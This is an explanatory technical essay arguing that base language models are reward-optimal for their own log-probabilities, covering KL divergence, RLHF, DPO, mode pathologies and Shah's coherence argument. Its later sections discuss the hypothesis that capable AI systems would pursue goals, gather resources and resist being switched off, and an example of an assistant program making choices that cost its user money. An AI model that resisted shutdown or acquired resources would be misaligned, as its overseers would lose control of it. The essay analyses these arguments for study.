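# Base language models as reward-optimal policies, and fine-tuning as an exponential tilt of the base model

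## Language models, policies and rewards: the background

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, given any preceding text. To build a chatbot such as ChatGPT, developers first train a neural network only to predict the next word in a very large corpus. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. They then train the network further on written demonstrations, people's comparisons between answers, or scores that a program computes, which produces a tuned model.

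Mathematically, base and fine-tuned language models differ less sharply than the usual descriptions of them suggest, and a few definitions are needed to see why. People say that the base model predicts text while the tuned model maximizes reward because much of fine-tuning takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions, and training strengthens those that earn a high numerical reward.

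### From tokens to whole texts

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole completion follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

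$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In a toy example, the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses this question to show how base models behave. A base model may well continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common on the web. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only three completions are possible.

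| Completion | Text | Base probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | "What is the capital of Germany?" | 0.6 |
| B | "Paris." | 0.3 |
| C | "Paris, a city on the Seine." | 0.1 |

The numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over far more completions. The first token is "What" with probability 0.6 or "Paris" with probability 0.4. After "Paris" comes a full stop with probability 0.75 or a comma with probability 0.25, and every other token has probability 1. So B has probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and C has probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

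Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the toy model's loss is 0.51 on a document that continues the prompt with A and 2.30 on one that continues it with C. If the corpus continues the prompt with A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, the average loss is 0.898, and no other set of probabilities gives a lower one. The loss does not depend on whether A is a useful reply to someone who wants to know the capital of France.

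The floor of 0.898 is the entropy of the corpus distribution, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Entropy is 0 for a distribution that always gives the same completion and ln 3, about 1.10, for an even split over three completions.

### KL divergence, in two directions

Any other model pays more than the floor, and the excess has a name, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions q and p it is

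$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

the average under q of the log-ratio of q to p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, which matters a good deal for fine-tuning. Write p for the toy probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and let q be a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Averaging under p gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=0.6\ln 2+0.3\ln 1+0.1\ln\tfrac14\approx 0.277$$

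while averaging under q gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p)=0.3\ln\tfrac12+0.3\ln 1+0.4\ln 4\approx 0.347$$

When p is the target and q is the model being trained, KL(p, q) is called the forward KL because it averages over the target, and KL(q, p) is called the reverse KL because it averages over the model's own output.

Forward and reverse KL differ sharply when the model gives no probability to a completion that the target produces. Suppose q gives A probability 2/3, B probability 1/3 and C probability zero. The forward KL is infinite, because the target produces C a tenth of the time. The reverse KL is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, because it averages over the model's completions, which never include C. This is why forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, terms Lambert also uses. Pretraining minimizes the forward KL from the corpus to the model, up to a constant that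 doesn't depend on the model. The penalty in most reinforcement learning on language models is a reverse KL.

### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat, the situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

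A language model already meets the definition of a policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt plus the tokens generated so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Each action only adds its token to the text, whereas a thermostat acts on a room whose physics it does not control. The reward is zero at every step until the text ends, when the whole text receives a single number. We can also treat the entire completion as one action, as Lambert does for most purposes. The two descriptions agree because, by the chain rule, the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

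Now give the toy completions rewards: 0 for A, ln 2 (about 0.693) for B and ln 4 (about 1.386) for C. The base model's expected reward is 0.3 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 1.386, or 0.347. The policy with the highest expected reward produces C every time and has entropy zero. On real models this kind of optimization goes wrong in familiar ways, and Zhao and colleagues list over-optimization of the reward model, degenerate outputs and a collapse of variety. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. With π for the model in training and π0 for the reference, they maximize

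$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The weight β is called the temperature. A related objective drops the reference model and instead adds β times the entropy of π. In both objectives, the reward dominates when β is small. Here is how three policies compare on the toy case when the base model is the reference and β is 1.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from base | Reward minus KL |
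| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Shifted model (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.762 | 0.347 | 0.416 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 1.386 | 2.303 | −0.916 |

The shifted model scores higher than the base model, and the policy that always answers C scores far lower than both. When β is lowered to 0.1, the always-C policy scores highest, with 1.156 against 0.728 for the shifted model. None of the three policies is optimal at either temperature. The optimal policy has an exact formula, which multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward.

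Zhao and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so their β is the inverse of the one here. The word "temperature" is also used for a related but different setting in text generation, which sharpens or flattens a finished model's next-token probabilities.

### How developers tune a base model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues pretraining on more carefully chosen text. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train on the same next-token loss, usually masking the prompt so that only the response contributes to the loss. Lambert puts the learning rate at 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. About 10,000 examples were enough for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern for later recipes, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million. On the toy prompt, demonstrations that answer questions would raise the probabilities of B and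 C and lower that of A. Nobody has to score the responses, because training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrations contain.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one response to another is e^r for the first divided by the sum of e^r for both, where r is a response's reward. With the toy rewards, raters would pick C over B two times in three, B over A two times in three, and C over A four times in five. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so setting A's reward to 0 is a convention. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises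 the probability of responses that score well, under the KL penalty above. Researchers call this method on-policy because the samples come from the model being trained.

Direct preference methods do not train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. It trains the language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalized objective as RLHF, and one can still compute the reward afterwards from the change in probabilities. Basic DPO generates no new text during training, so it takes less compute and is easier to run than RLHF.

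### What developers use in 2026

All of these methods remain in use, mostly in combination. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a typical recipe as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and the models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) were trained in that order. Both papers study how to detect training data, so they are a fair guide to what researchers consider normal but weak evidence about any particular commercial system. Technical reports on individual models show more variety. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model that was distilled from a larger one, then trained with one pass of DPO, followed by alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. The pipeline in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has no DPO stage among its main steps, which are SFT, distillation, and then reinforcement learning, including RLHF, on several rewards at once.

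The reinforcement learning at the end of such pipelines often uses verifiable rewards instead of human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is a reward, either 0 or 1, minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. This is the RLHF objective with the program's check in place of the reward model. SFT followed by reinforcement learning is a common recipe for open-weight reasoning models, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), although some developers stop after SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions.

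Distillation has also gone from a way of making small models to a regular last stage of training. In the multi-teacher version that Lambert describes in the September 2026 edition of his book, developers train several specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then train one student to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the student generated. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

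Lambert reports that a KL penalty towards a reference model is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF. He judges DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but says developers of leading models still use direct methods such as DPO extensively because they are simple. He also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published their full procedures, so any survey of methods leans towards open-weight models.

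### The question

In the toy prompt, pretraining gave probability 0.6 to replying with another question, because that matched the corpus. Preference training with rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 would lower that probability, because raters like that reply least. But the base model's probabilities already maximize a reward. If each completion's reward is its log-probability under the base model, and the objective includes an entropy bonus at β = 1, no policy scores higher than (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Having an objective therefore doesn't distinguish the tuned model from the base model, which leaves the question of what preference tuning adds.

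## Every distribution is optimal for its own log-probability

The claim that no policy beats the base model on its own log-probability follows from a short identity, and nothing in the identity is specific to language. Let q be any policy over completions, r any reward and H(q) the entropy of q. The objective is

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]+\beta H(q)$$

Build a distribution from the reward by exponentiating it:

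$$p_r(x)=\frac{e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it has to be finite. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log p_r(x) + β log Z. Substitute this into J and write the entropy out as −Σ q log q:

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z+\beta\sum_x q(x)\log p_r(x)-\beta\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p_r)$$

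Only the KL term depends on q, so the best policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from p_r. The inequality log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, finishes the proof:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q,p_r)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p_r(x)}{q(x)}\le\sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p_r(x)}{q(x)}-1\right)\le 0$$

Equality holds only when q = p_r, so p_r is the unique optimum. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) call this the Gibbs variational principle in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a constant c to the reward multiplies every exponential and Z by e^(c/β). This factor cancels, so the optimal policy stays the same, while the maximum score rises by c.

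Now set r = β log p for any distribution p. Then e^(r/β) is just p, which already adds up to one, so Z = 1 and

$$J(q)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$$

The optimal policy is p itself, which scores zero, and every other policy scores below zero. The proof does not depend on where p came from, so a trained network, an untrained network with random weights and a loaded die are all optimal in this sense. Similar constructions exist for agents of any kind.

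Here are four policies on the toy prompt, with β = 1 and the base model's log-probabilities as rewards (−0.51 for A, −1.20 for B, −2.30 for C).

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Even split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.34 | 1.10 | −0.24 |
| Shifted model (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | −1.44 | 1.09 | −0.35 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |

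### The entropy term does the work

The ranking changes without the entropy column. Always answering A gets an expected reward of −0.51, which no policy can beat, while the base model gets −0.90. So "the base model maximizes log-probability" is false in the ordinary sense of "maximize". The base model's expected reward is 0.39 lower, but its entropy bonus more than makes up the difference.

The weight on the entropy also has to match the scale of the reward. With the reward fixed at log p, the optimum is proportional to p^(1/β), so it equals the base model only when β = 1. At β = 2 the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At β = 0.5 they are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as β falls towards zero, the probability of A approaches 1.

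*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) uses a model's own log-probability as a reward. In its experiments, a model generated 50 responses to each prompt and was then fine-tuned on the response to which it had given the highest probability. For Phi3.5-Mini, a small instruction-tuned model, this raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems to 19 per cent above that of the original model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The average log-probability of its responses also rose, so sampling from the original model had not already maximized log-probability.

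More of this reward isn't always better, though. Huang and colleagues also tested the selection step without any training. Choosing the most likely of N samples beat taking a single sample for every pair of model and task, but in some cases accuracy fell as N grew, partly because the most likely responses were short and skipped the working.

### The most probable output is often a bad one

Finding a model's single most probable output (its mode) is much harder than sampling. Huang and colleagues note that it is NP-hard in the worst case, whereas sampling takes one pass through the text. The mode can also differ from a typical sample. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence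 has around 90 heads.

For text, the mode can be much stranger than a run of heads. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) computed the exact mode of a neural English-to-German translation model for each of 2,169 sentences. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. Beam search, the standard approximate method, scored 30.3 because it missed the mode for more than half of the sentences.

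Stahlberg and Byrne read this as a serious failure of the model, and their stronger model did have fewer empty modes (25.8%). Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a perfectly trained model can have the same problem. This can happen when a model spreads probability over many variants of a reply, leaving each variant less probable than some other single completion. In the toy prompt, suppose the base model's 0.6 for A is split evenly among three questions, about Germany, Italy and Spain. Each has probability 0.2, so B, at 0.3, is now the most probable completion, although the model still replies with a question 60 per cent of the time.

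Yoshida and colleagues give a larger example. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples are one of 10 bad strings. A bad string is the mode unless that fraction is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If the fraction were one in a trillion, a model that had learned this distribution perfectly would have a bad string as its mode but would produce one only once in a trillion samples.

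They also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, and found an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7%. The base model's figure is probably partly due to the prompts, which used Alpaca's instruction format. But most of the prompts with a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer, as the argument about spread-out probability predicts. Even with the empty string blocked, 17.2% of the modes were "\end{code}", which is LaTeX markup, according to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that extends the LLaMA experiments.

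LLaMA-7B is small and old, so I wouldn't assume the exact percentages hold for current models. The arithmetic doesn't depend on model size, though.

### Token by token, with no look-ahead

So far each completion has been a single action, but the result also holds when each token is a separate action. Each token then gets the reward β log p(token | prefix), and each step adds a bonus of β times the entropy of the next-token distribution. By the chain rule, the token rewards add up to β log p of the whole completion, so the problem is unchanged.

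A policy that acts in steps normally has to consider how good its position will be after each step. In the entropy-regularized setting, the quantity that measures this is the soft value of a prefix s:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+V(sa)}{\beta}\right)$$

where a ranges over the possible next tokens and sa is the prefix with a added. The optimal policy chooses a with probability proportional to the exponential inside the sum. Work backwards from the end of the text, where nothing remains to be earned and V = 0. One step earlier, each exponential is p(a | s), these add up to 1, and β log 1 = 0. The same happens at every earlier prefix. On the toy prompt with β = 1, the soft value after "Paris" is log(0.75 + 0.25) = 0, and at the start it is log(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.

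So the soft value is zero everywhere, and the optimal policy samples each token from p(a | s) without looking ahead. The conditional probabilities already account for the future. For example, "Paris" has probability 0.4 because B and C have 0.3 and 0.1. This is also why sampling one token at a time gives exact samples of whole texts, as Aboulalaâ points out. Taking the most likely token at each step, however, may not give the most likely text. The three questions have probability 0.2 each, so the most likely first token is "What", and a program that takes it can only finish with a completion of probability 0.2, even though "Paris." has probability 0.3.

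The optimal policy has to look ahead again once the entropy weight β is smaller than the scale of the reward. With reward log p and β = 1/4, the optimal distribution over texts is proportional to p⁴. The soft value is now −0.82 after "What", because the probability there is split three ways, and −0.28 after "Paris", so the optimal policy starts with "Paris" 63 per cent of the time. Raising each next-token distribution to the fourth power separately and renormalizing would instead start with "What" 84 per cent of the time.

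Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025) proposed in *Reasoning with Sampling*, uses this difference by drawing whole responses from p^α without further training. Later work, described in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), split the resulting token probabilities into the base model's low-temperature probabilities and a factor for the quality of what follows. That factor corresponds to the soft value here.

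Karan and Du found that responses with higher probability under the base model tended to reason better, but an intermediate α seemed to work best in their experiments. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried α = 4 with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 9.58% to 13.75% on the 30 problems from 2025 and stayed at 10.00% on the 90 from 2022 to 2024. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. These failures look much like the bad modes described above, already appearing at α = 4.

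### Other rewards for the same probabilities

The zero soft value belongs to one choice of token rewards, and other choices give the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal once entropy counts. For text that ends, and without discounting of later rewards, their formula becomes

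$$r(s,a)=\beta\log p(a\mid s)+v(s)-v(sa)$$

where v is any function of the prefix that is zero at the end of a text. Whatever v we choose, the optimal policy is p and the soft value is v.

On the toy prompt, let v be 1 after "Paris" and 0 elsewhere. The token "Paris" now earns −1.92 instead of −0.92, and the full stop and the comma after it each earn 1 more. The policy and the total for each completion stay the same, but an agent with these rewards has to look ahead to see that "Paris" is worth choosing. An observer who knows only the probabilities can't tell whether the model is myopic (Cao and colleagues' word for an agent with a constant value function) or is accepting a small loss now for a gain later. The value of v can be chosen freely for each prefix. Belomestny and colleagues find the same family of rewards in a more general setting and pick out one member by a least-squares rule.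 The rule makes the answer unique only by convention, because the behaviour fits every member equally well.

The same objective can also be described, less impressively, as fine-tuning with no reward. The fine-tuning objective is expected reward minus β KL(π, π0). Setting the reference model π0 to the base model p and the reward to zero for every completion leaves −β KL(π, p), which equals the log-probability reward plus the entropy bonus. The log-probability version rewards likelier text and adds a bonus for variety, while the zero-reward version gives every completion the same reward and penalizes the policy for moving away from p.

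Combining the two versions counts log p twice. Huang and colleagues consider using the base model's log-probability as the reward together with a KL penalty towards the base model. At β = 1, the optimum is proportional to p², which on the toy prompt gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) instead of the base model's distribution.

I don't think the probabilities alone determine which version is right. The entropy version measures distance from the uniform distribution over completions, and the constant-reward version measures it from the base model. Any other starting distribution that gives every completion a nonzero probability would lead to another reward.

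### The loss, the ascribed reward and an objective inside the network

People discussing what a base model "maximizes" tend to conflate its training loss, the reward an observer attributes to it, and an objective the network itself might represent.

The pretraining loss depends on the network's parameters and a corpus that stays fixed during training. The log-probability reward is computed from the model's own output, so it changes with every training step, and the model is always exactly optimal for it. A toy model that gave A, B and C a third each would have a loss of 1.10 on the corpus, above the floor of 0.90, but it would still be optimal for its own log-probability reward, which would be the same for all three completions.

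The claim that a base model is optimal has more substance if the reward is the log-probability under the corpus distribution, because a base model may not be optimal for that reward. With the entropy bonus, the model's score is minus β times the reverse KL from the model to the corpus, whereas pretraining minimizes the forward KL. Both KLs are zero if the model fits the corpus perfectly, but they can differ greatly if it doesn't. The toy model that never produces C has a small reverse KL and an infinite forward KL, so it is nearly optimal for the corpus reward but about as bad as possible on the pretraining loss.

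An objective represented inside the network would be a different thing, a quantity that the network computes for possible continuations and that affects which one it makes likely. The closest thing we can easily observe is the set of scores that go into the softmax, which Aboulalaâ notes are the log-probabilities of the next token up to a shared constant. One standard sampling method even draws each token by maximization. It adds independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every score and takes the highest total, which picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

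But the sampling program does that maximizing after the network has finished, and the scores cover only the next token. Ordinary generation doesn't compute the log-probability of a whole completion before choosing how to begin it. A network might still evaluate possible continuations in its earlier layers, by likelihood or by something else. Researchers would have to examine those layers to find out, because a network that does this and one that doesn't can have identical output probabilities.

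## What it shows that any behaviour maximizes some reward

The log-probability reward needs a system that assigns probabilities to its outputs. A blunter construction works for anything that acts at all. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts from an agent's complete policy. The policy gives one action for every history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. He then defines a utility, the decision theorist's word for a number that measures how much an agent values something:

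$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the policy takes action }a\text{ after history }h\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent earns 1 at every step, and an agent that acts differently earns less. Shah, an AI safety researcher, notes that others had used the construction before him.

A reward of one point for each token the policy would choose needs a small fix when an episode can end. Take a model that always answers the toy prompt with "Paris.", and count each word and punctuation mark as a token. Suppose that, if someone forced its first token to be "What", it would continue with "is the capital of Germany?". Answering "Paris." earns 2 points. Starting with "What" earns nothing for the first token but 6 points for the rest, so the model's own policy isn't the best one. The fix is to give no points after the first departure from the policy. Starting with "What" then earns 0, and "Paris."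 earns 2, more than any other text.

Models that sample need more care, because the prefix alone doesn't determine their next token. Without an entropy bonus, the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, so a mixture can be optimal only if everything in it has the same utility. The toy base model (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is therefore optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between A, B and C, and for that agent (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) is just as good. The log-probability reward avoids this tie only with the entropy bonus. Alternatively, an observer can count the sampler's random noise as part of the history. The prefix and the noise together determine the token, so Shah's utility applies unchanged.

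### Shah's argument

Shah was responding to an argument about coherence. Suppose that an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and ends up where it began, three cents poorer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, shows that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, which rule out such cycles, the agent acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

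Some people who worry about AI took this further. They expected a very capable system to look coherent, and so to look like a maximizer of expected utility. From this they concluded that it would pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off. Shah's argument is aimed at that last step:

1. For every policy, there is a utility function that the policy maximizes.
2. Some policies are not goal-directed.
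3. So a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed.

The construction proves premise 1. For premise 2, Shah relies on examples, such as a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that looks up its action for each history in a randomly generated table. He admits that his notion of goal-directed behaviour is a fuzzy intuition without a formal definition. Someone could reject premise 2 by defining "goal-directed" broadly enough to include the twitching robot, but goal-directedness in that sense would not be a reason for worry.

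Shah's robot has no reason to protect its motors and power supply, unlike a machine that tried to twitch as often as possible. If the robot breaks down and stops twitching, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns the highest utility to stopping at exactly that moment.

Shah's argument shows that we can't infer that the base model has preferences from the fact that it maximizes a reward. The base model does maximize a reward, given the entropy bonus, but so do an untrained network and a loaded die. The argument also applies to the tuned model, which is optimal for its own log-probabilities in the same way.

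The fact that developers used a reward to train a tuned model supports a different argument, one based on how the model was made. That argument still needs a step from the reward in the training program to something in the network, and the model's probabilities don't provide it. The shifted model (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) could result from reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, or from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that contain A, B and C in those proportions.

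None of this shows that either model lacks preferences. It only removes one way of arguing that they have them.

### Why an ascribed reward can still mean something

Although any behaviour maximizes some reward, calling something a maximizer can still be informative if the claim limits what the reward can be. Similarly, any ten points with different horizontal positions lie on some polynomial curve of degree nine or less, so we learn nothing about the points from the fact that such a curve exists. We would learn a lot from finding that they lie on a straight line, because most sets of ten points don't.

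Rewards work similarly. From the thermostat's reward for staying near its target, an observer can predict that the heater will come on when someone opens a window in January, even in a house the observer has never visited. Shah's utility for the same thermostat allows no predictions until the observer has a complete list of what the thermostat does. An observer who has seen only one run is no better off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes that case, where the agent may simply have a utility function that rates this history above every other.

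Suppose a language model's replies to a thousand prompts fit the reward "one point for answering the question directly". An observer can test this on another prompt, and the model may fail. The model can't fail the corresponding test for the log-probability reward, because the observer would have to compute that reward from the model's probabilities on the new prompt.

Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah in 2019, accepted the argument but thought it missed that a system seems goal-directed to us when treating it as a maximizer is our best way of predicting it. The twitching robot fails this test because we can predict it just as well with the much shorter description "it twitches again". Such tests depend on how simple the ascribed reward is, which raises its own difficulties.

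### Histories, states and the same option twice

Restricting what a utility may depend on also gives the claim content. Shah's U depends on the entire history and on the action itself. If utility instead depends only on what the agent holds at the end, and more money is better, the fruit trader's trades are not optimal, because it could have kept its apple and its three cents. A utility that depends on histories can make the same trades optimal, because the trader may value the history that contains them above all others.

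We can't rule out preferences about histories, though, because people have them. In an example from Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The airline hasn't tricked them out of two fares, because they wanted to visit Paris. Similarly, Shah argues that a utility function over snapshots of the world can't capture everything we care about, and that nothing in the theorem obliges an AI system to have such a utility function.

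Philosophers of preference call this the problem of fine individuation. Suppose a woman picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. Her choices look circular only if the banana she turned down is the same option as the banana she later took. But she may regard "a banana when I could have had an apple" and "a banana when I could have had a cherry" as different options. Her three choices then involve six options, each appearing only once, so there is no cycle. Options can always be divided this way, so no sequence of choices can prove that someone's preferences are circular.

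One remedy is to ask her whether she was drawing these distinctions. This works poorly for a language model, because its answer would be another completion, which the log-probability reward also covers.

The problem also makes "maximize expected utility" unhelpful as advice. Decision theorists construct the utility function from the agent's preferences. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, the agent already maximizes the function, and if they don't, no such function exists. Telling a model to maximize its log-probability reward is similarly unhelpful, because every model is already optimal for the reward defined by its own log-probabilities.

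Restricting utilities to states of the world rules out some behaviour, but only if the states don't record what the agent did. For a language model, the obvious state is the text so far, which is a complete record of the model's actions. A reward on finished texts can therefore be as arbitrary as any reward on histories. For example, it can give 1 to the exact text that the model writes and 0 to everything else. The log-probability reward is also a function of the finished text. The restriction would rule something out only if utility depended on a fact outside the text, such as whether the reader now knows the capital of France.

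### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility, but she objects to the conclusion that coherence has no bearing on what an AI system will do. Shah's argument is about logical implication, and Grace thinks that probability matters more. Coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without ruling any out.

She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. An observer could make these choices look coherent by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if the mechanism inside it actually favours better memberships and saving money,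 and weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, that inconsistency needs correcting even though the observer's explanation fits the behaviour.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

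She suggests three ways incoherence could shrink. The agent may revise itself, its makers may revise it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. Preference tuning gives a small example of the second. Suppose that raters prefer C to B, B to A and A to C, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single number, so it can't represent a cycle, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. Fitting the reward model therefore averages out the raters' inconsistency before the language model is tuned.

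Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is in general. She notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and concedes that the pressure may not apply to something with no preferences at all. In the discussion under her post, she distinguished having goals weakly, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having weak goals, and thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

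Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in that discussion, didn't think the pressure had a clear meaning yet. Grace's reply depends on preferences inside the agent, and nobody has defined these well without going back to behaviour. He compared utility to a character's health points in a computer game. We can prove theorems about health points, and they resemble something real, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. This is a serious problem for applying Grace's argument to a base model, because we can't look for conflicts between preferences in a network until we know what counts as one.

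### What training on outcomes adds

A more practical reply to Shah is that training gets rid of peculiar utilities. If a developer trains the fruit trader with reinforcement learning and rewards it for the money it has at the end, policies that trade in circles earn less, so training weakens them. A utility that favours circular trades is logically possible, but the trained trader is unlikely to have it.

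This shows what Shah's argument leaves out, though I don't think it refutes him. The case for expecting dangerous behaviour has two parts. Something has to make the agent care about outcomes, and then competence at bringing them about leads it to acquire resources and protect itself. The theorem doesn't establish the first part. Training on outcomes might make an agent care about them, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training on outcomes in a fairly plain sense.

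This gives us a reason to treat some tuned models differently from base models. Pretraining scores each token against the corpus, without scoring what the text leads to. But the reason comes from the training procedure, and we wouldn't have it if we knew only that both models maximize some reward.

Training on outcomes can remove only habits that lower reward in the situations that come up in training. If two correct proofs differ in wording, a program that checks the answer gives both the same score, so training puts no direct pressure on the wording. A model could keep any number of odd habits that don't affect its score.

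### The reward of a pure predictor

Some AI safety researchers have tried to use the ascribed reward constructively, by asking what sort of utility a predictor's training would give it. They describe this utility as broad, dense and shallow. It is broad because it covers every context in the corpus, and dense because each token gets its own score immediately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward, so training can favour whatever intermediate steps help to earn it.

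A shallow utility depends only on which action the agent takes in each context. Producing the right token satisfies it immediately, so the agent has no reason to change the world first. The agent is also perfectly coherent, so it has no inconsistency that others could exploit. The log-probability reward fits this description when each token is rewarded with its own log-probability, because the optimal policy then chooses each token without considering later ones.

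The shallowness, however, comes from that choice of token rewards. Cao and colleagues showed that other token rewards have the same optimal policy and do require looking ahead. So the claim that a base model's utility is shallow has to rest on the training signal, and on the assumption that such a signal produces a network with shallow utility, rather than on the model's probabilities. The signal constrains the network mostly on text like the corpus. In principle, a network could predict such text very well using an internal objective that becomes apparent only on other text, though it's hard to see why training would find that before something simpler.

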